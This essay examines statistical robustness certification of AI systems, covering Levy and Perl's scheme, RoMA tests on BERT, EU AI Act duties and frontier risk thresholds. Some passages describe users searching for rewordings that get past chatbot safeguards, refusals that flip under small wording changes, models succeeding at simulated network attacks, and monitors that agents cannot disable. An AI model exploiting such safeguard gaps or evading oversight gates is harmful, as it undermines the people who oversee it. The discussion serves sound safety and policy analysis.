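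The first stage of the scheme is a value judgement and the second is a measurement. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, since whoever sets one implicitly accepts that some people will die in accidents at legal speeds. The second stage requires only access to the system's inputs and outputs, so an independent body could repeat the test, and a failed repeat would invalidate the certificate.

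If the scores do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl say, the developer can either narrow the range of disturbances until they fit and mark the rest as uncertified, or test every possible input in the range. A runtime monitor would check for conditions outside the certified range and trigger a safe manoeuvre, such as stopping the car.

The second stage relies, like RoMA, on a fitted tail and on the enormous samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires at 10⁻⁹. The first stage needs neither, so a regulator could set p* and the disturbances as Levy and Perl suggest, then ask for evidence from failure-free trials, rare-event splitting or proofs instead.

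### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a camera network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. They set p* at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise:

P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure, given disturbance i) ≤ p*

The exposure weight ωᵢ is how often the car meets disturbance i. Levy and Perl set ω to 1 for sensor noise, which is always present, and give no figures for the other two disturbances. The table uses invented weights and an invented split of the budget. The last column applies the zero-failure rule at 99% confidence.

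| Disturbance | Exposure weight | Share of the budget | Failures allowed per hour of exposure | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 150 million |
| Scratched lens | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |
| Sensor noise | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12 billion |

Splitting the budget helps with the rare disturbances but makes sensor noise harder to test, because the limit for noise is now less than half the original and its exposure weight does not loosen that limit. Levy and Perl also expect that a lens, once scratched, will often cause failures. If failures occurred in 1% of the affected hours, scratches alone would contribute 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, ten thousand times the whole budget.

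The example is an illustration and does not certify a system. Levy and Perl report no sampled images, measured failure rate, or pass or fail result. They call it a proof of concept and leave testing on a real system to future work, although their conclusion describes the example's output as "a concrete, auditable certificate".

The procedure also leaves out some failures. It samples only images that the network labels correctly, so it ignores pedestrians the network misses in clear conditions. It tests only the "pedestrian detected" category, so it wouldn't count braking for a pedestrian who isn't there. A sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash, and an aviation-style hazard assessment would give it a separate severity class and limit.

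The choice of 10⁻⁹ also needs a better argument. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per vehicle hour at an average of 30 miles per hour. Emergency braking usually backs up a driver, so a missed pedestrian is fatal only if the driver also fails to stop. A system that missed pedestrians far more often than 10⁻⁹ times per hour could still save many lives. Levy and Perl want public deliberation to settle such questions, but their example uses aviation's number.

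### RoMA on language models

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy and colleagues applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Other developers had trained both versions to label sentences as positive or negative. One was the best-performing version saved during training, and the other was the last one saved. Neither writes text, so both are much simpler than a chatbot.

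In one experiment, the researchers created up to 1,000 variants of each sentence by replacing words with others of similar meaning. The other experiment was the typing-error test described earlier, in which they could check RoMA's estimates by trying every single-character error. The table also includes results for the second version and for word replacement.

| | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
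| Word replacement: sentences with normally distributed scores | 81.60% | 75.07% |
| Word replacement: estimated robustness | 97.18% | 96.60% |
| Typing errors: estimated robustness | 94.44% | 93.94% |
| Typing errors: exact robustness | 94.61% | 93.84% |

Although the typing-error scores failed the normality test, the estimates ranked the two versions correctly. RoMA therefore looks useful for comparing models that fail on about one input in 20, but this result is not evidence that it can compare models that fail much more rarely.

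The exhaustive check was possible because there are few single-letter errors. A sentence of 100 letters has 100 × 25 = 2,500 of them, but about 3.1 million ways to get two letters wrong. Testing every input, the second of Levy and Perl's fallbacks, therefore quickly becomes impractical as the number of wrong letters increases.

When the scores under typing errors fail the normality test, Levy and Perl also suggest certifying the model against word replacements instead, since most of those scores pass. But that certificate would not cover typing errors, which users will keep making.

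### Robustness duties in the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires risk management, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article sets a failure probability or specifies what evidence a provider must produce. Levy and Perl propose their certificate as that evidence. p* would be the acceptable level of residual risk under Article 9, and the measured bound would support the robustness claim under Article 15.

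The certificate would meet only part of Article 15, because the article also covers cybersecurity and RoMA's developers exclude deliberate attacks. It could still improve on current practice, since legal research cited by Levy and Perl shows that providers largely certify themselves. An outside assessor can repeat a statistical test more easily than judge a description of good procedures.

These duties do not apply yet. When Levy and Perl wrote in April 2026, most were due to take effect on 2 August. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education. For AI built into products covered by section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

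Cars and aircraft come under section B of that annex, so the Act affects them mainly through their own sectors' rules, including EASA's planned AI rules for aviation. Article 15 would therefore not directly govern the braking system in Levy and Perl's example.

The Act's duty to report incidents also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that incidents like a recent one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

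### Why general-purpose models are harder

A failure rate depends on the mix of inputs, and a general-purpose model has no fixed mix. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 medical questions and 1 in 10,000 other questions. If medical questions rise from 1% to 10% of the questions it receives, its overall failure rate rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, even though the model is unchanged.

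Developers often change the model, and they may also change its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches. Pan and colleagues argue that developers must retest the affected parts after any such change, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes testing before release as "a moving target" for this reason, and adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness standards.

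The assumption that disturbances arise by chance is also much weaker. Airline passengers don't usually try to make the runway camera fail, but many chatbot users look for wording that gets past the safeguards. Suppose one random rewording in a million produces a forbidden answer. A user who tries 10,000 random rewordings has only a 1% chance of finding one, but a determined user can learn from near misses or use a program to search. If that user posts the successful wording online, others can copy it. The failure rate then depends on how many people want the forbidden answer rather than on the one-in-a-million chance.

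Chance disturbances still matter for language models. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording or formatting made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Rates this high can be measured by counting the switches, without RoMA's curve.

### Narrower uses, security tests and retesting

One response is to certify a particular use instead of the whole model. If a hospital uses a language model only to sort messages into "urgent" and "routine", engineers can measure the mix of messages and count each kind of mistake. They can also set a stricter limit for urgent messages marked routine than for the reverse. Aviation regulators similarly approve a computer for particular functions on a particular aircraft. The hospital's certificate would not cover a nurse's questions to the same model about drug doses, so the hospital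 would have to block such questions or test for them. This approach works for many business applications, but it leaves out the open-ended use that makes general-purpose models hard to assess.

Developers can handle attackers through a separate security assessment, in which testers search for the most damaging inputs and record how much effort each takes to find. The probability of failure under random noise can then measure accidental failures only. A public chatbot needs both assessments before release, because its operators can't keep attackers out. Pan and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's actions with an independent gate that the agent can't disable, like a runtime monitor on an aircraft. They caution against multiplying the failure rates of several agents that use the same model, since such agents often fail together.

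Retesting after each update is easier to automate for software than for an aircraft. If one trial costs a cent, the 460,000 failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per trial would cost $4,600 after each update, and supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ would cost $46 million. Both figures depend on a program being able to judge every answer reliably.

Repeated testing also gives bad systems more chances to pass. At 99% confidence, a model just above the limit passes about 1% of the time by luck. If a developer submits 69 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 50%. An authority would need to count failed attempts and demand stronger evidence after each one.

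### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

The largest AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A panel convened for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on two criteria for quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework referred to "severe public safety risks" without giving a probability.

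*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher, arguing that AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering while using unverifiable thresholds that are weaker than established ones.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to calculate a common threshold for cyberattacks. Their formula resembles a fault-tree calculation with a cost attached:

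expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, safeguards would have to cut exposure to a capable model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. That figure is proportional to an estimate of global cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose most of the other inputs themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

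The lowest proposed threshold for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network was distinguishable from zero. The test uses the lower end of a confidence interval, which is above zero after even one success, so in practice a single success is enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Outside assessors could check this threshold now, but no authority can enforce it across companies.

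The effect of a risk limit depends on the period it covers as well as its size. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that, in its scenario, a developer could stay within a monthly ceiling on the risk of catastrophe throughout and still reach a total probability of 77.2%. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The cap reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are illustrative inputs, not forecasts, but they show that a proposal can follow aviation's procedure and still be far less safe than aviation.

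Some researchers doubt that aviation's numerical targets will work outside aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) predicts that many quantitative safety methods will be hard to apply to frontier AI, but finds more promise in an equivalent of integrity levels, which resemble aviation's development assurance levels. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can conceal how uncertain its inputs are. Aviation regulators could derive their target from an accident record, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

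The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with part of this uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that users bypass. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave this margin out.
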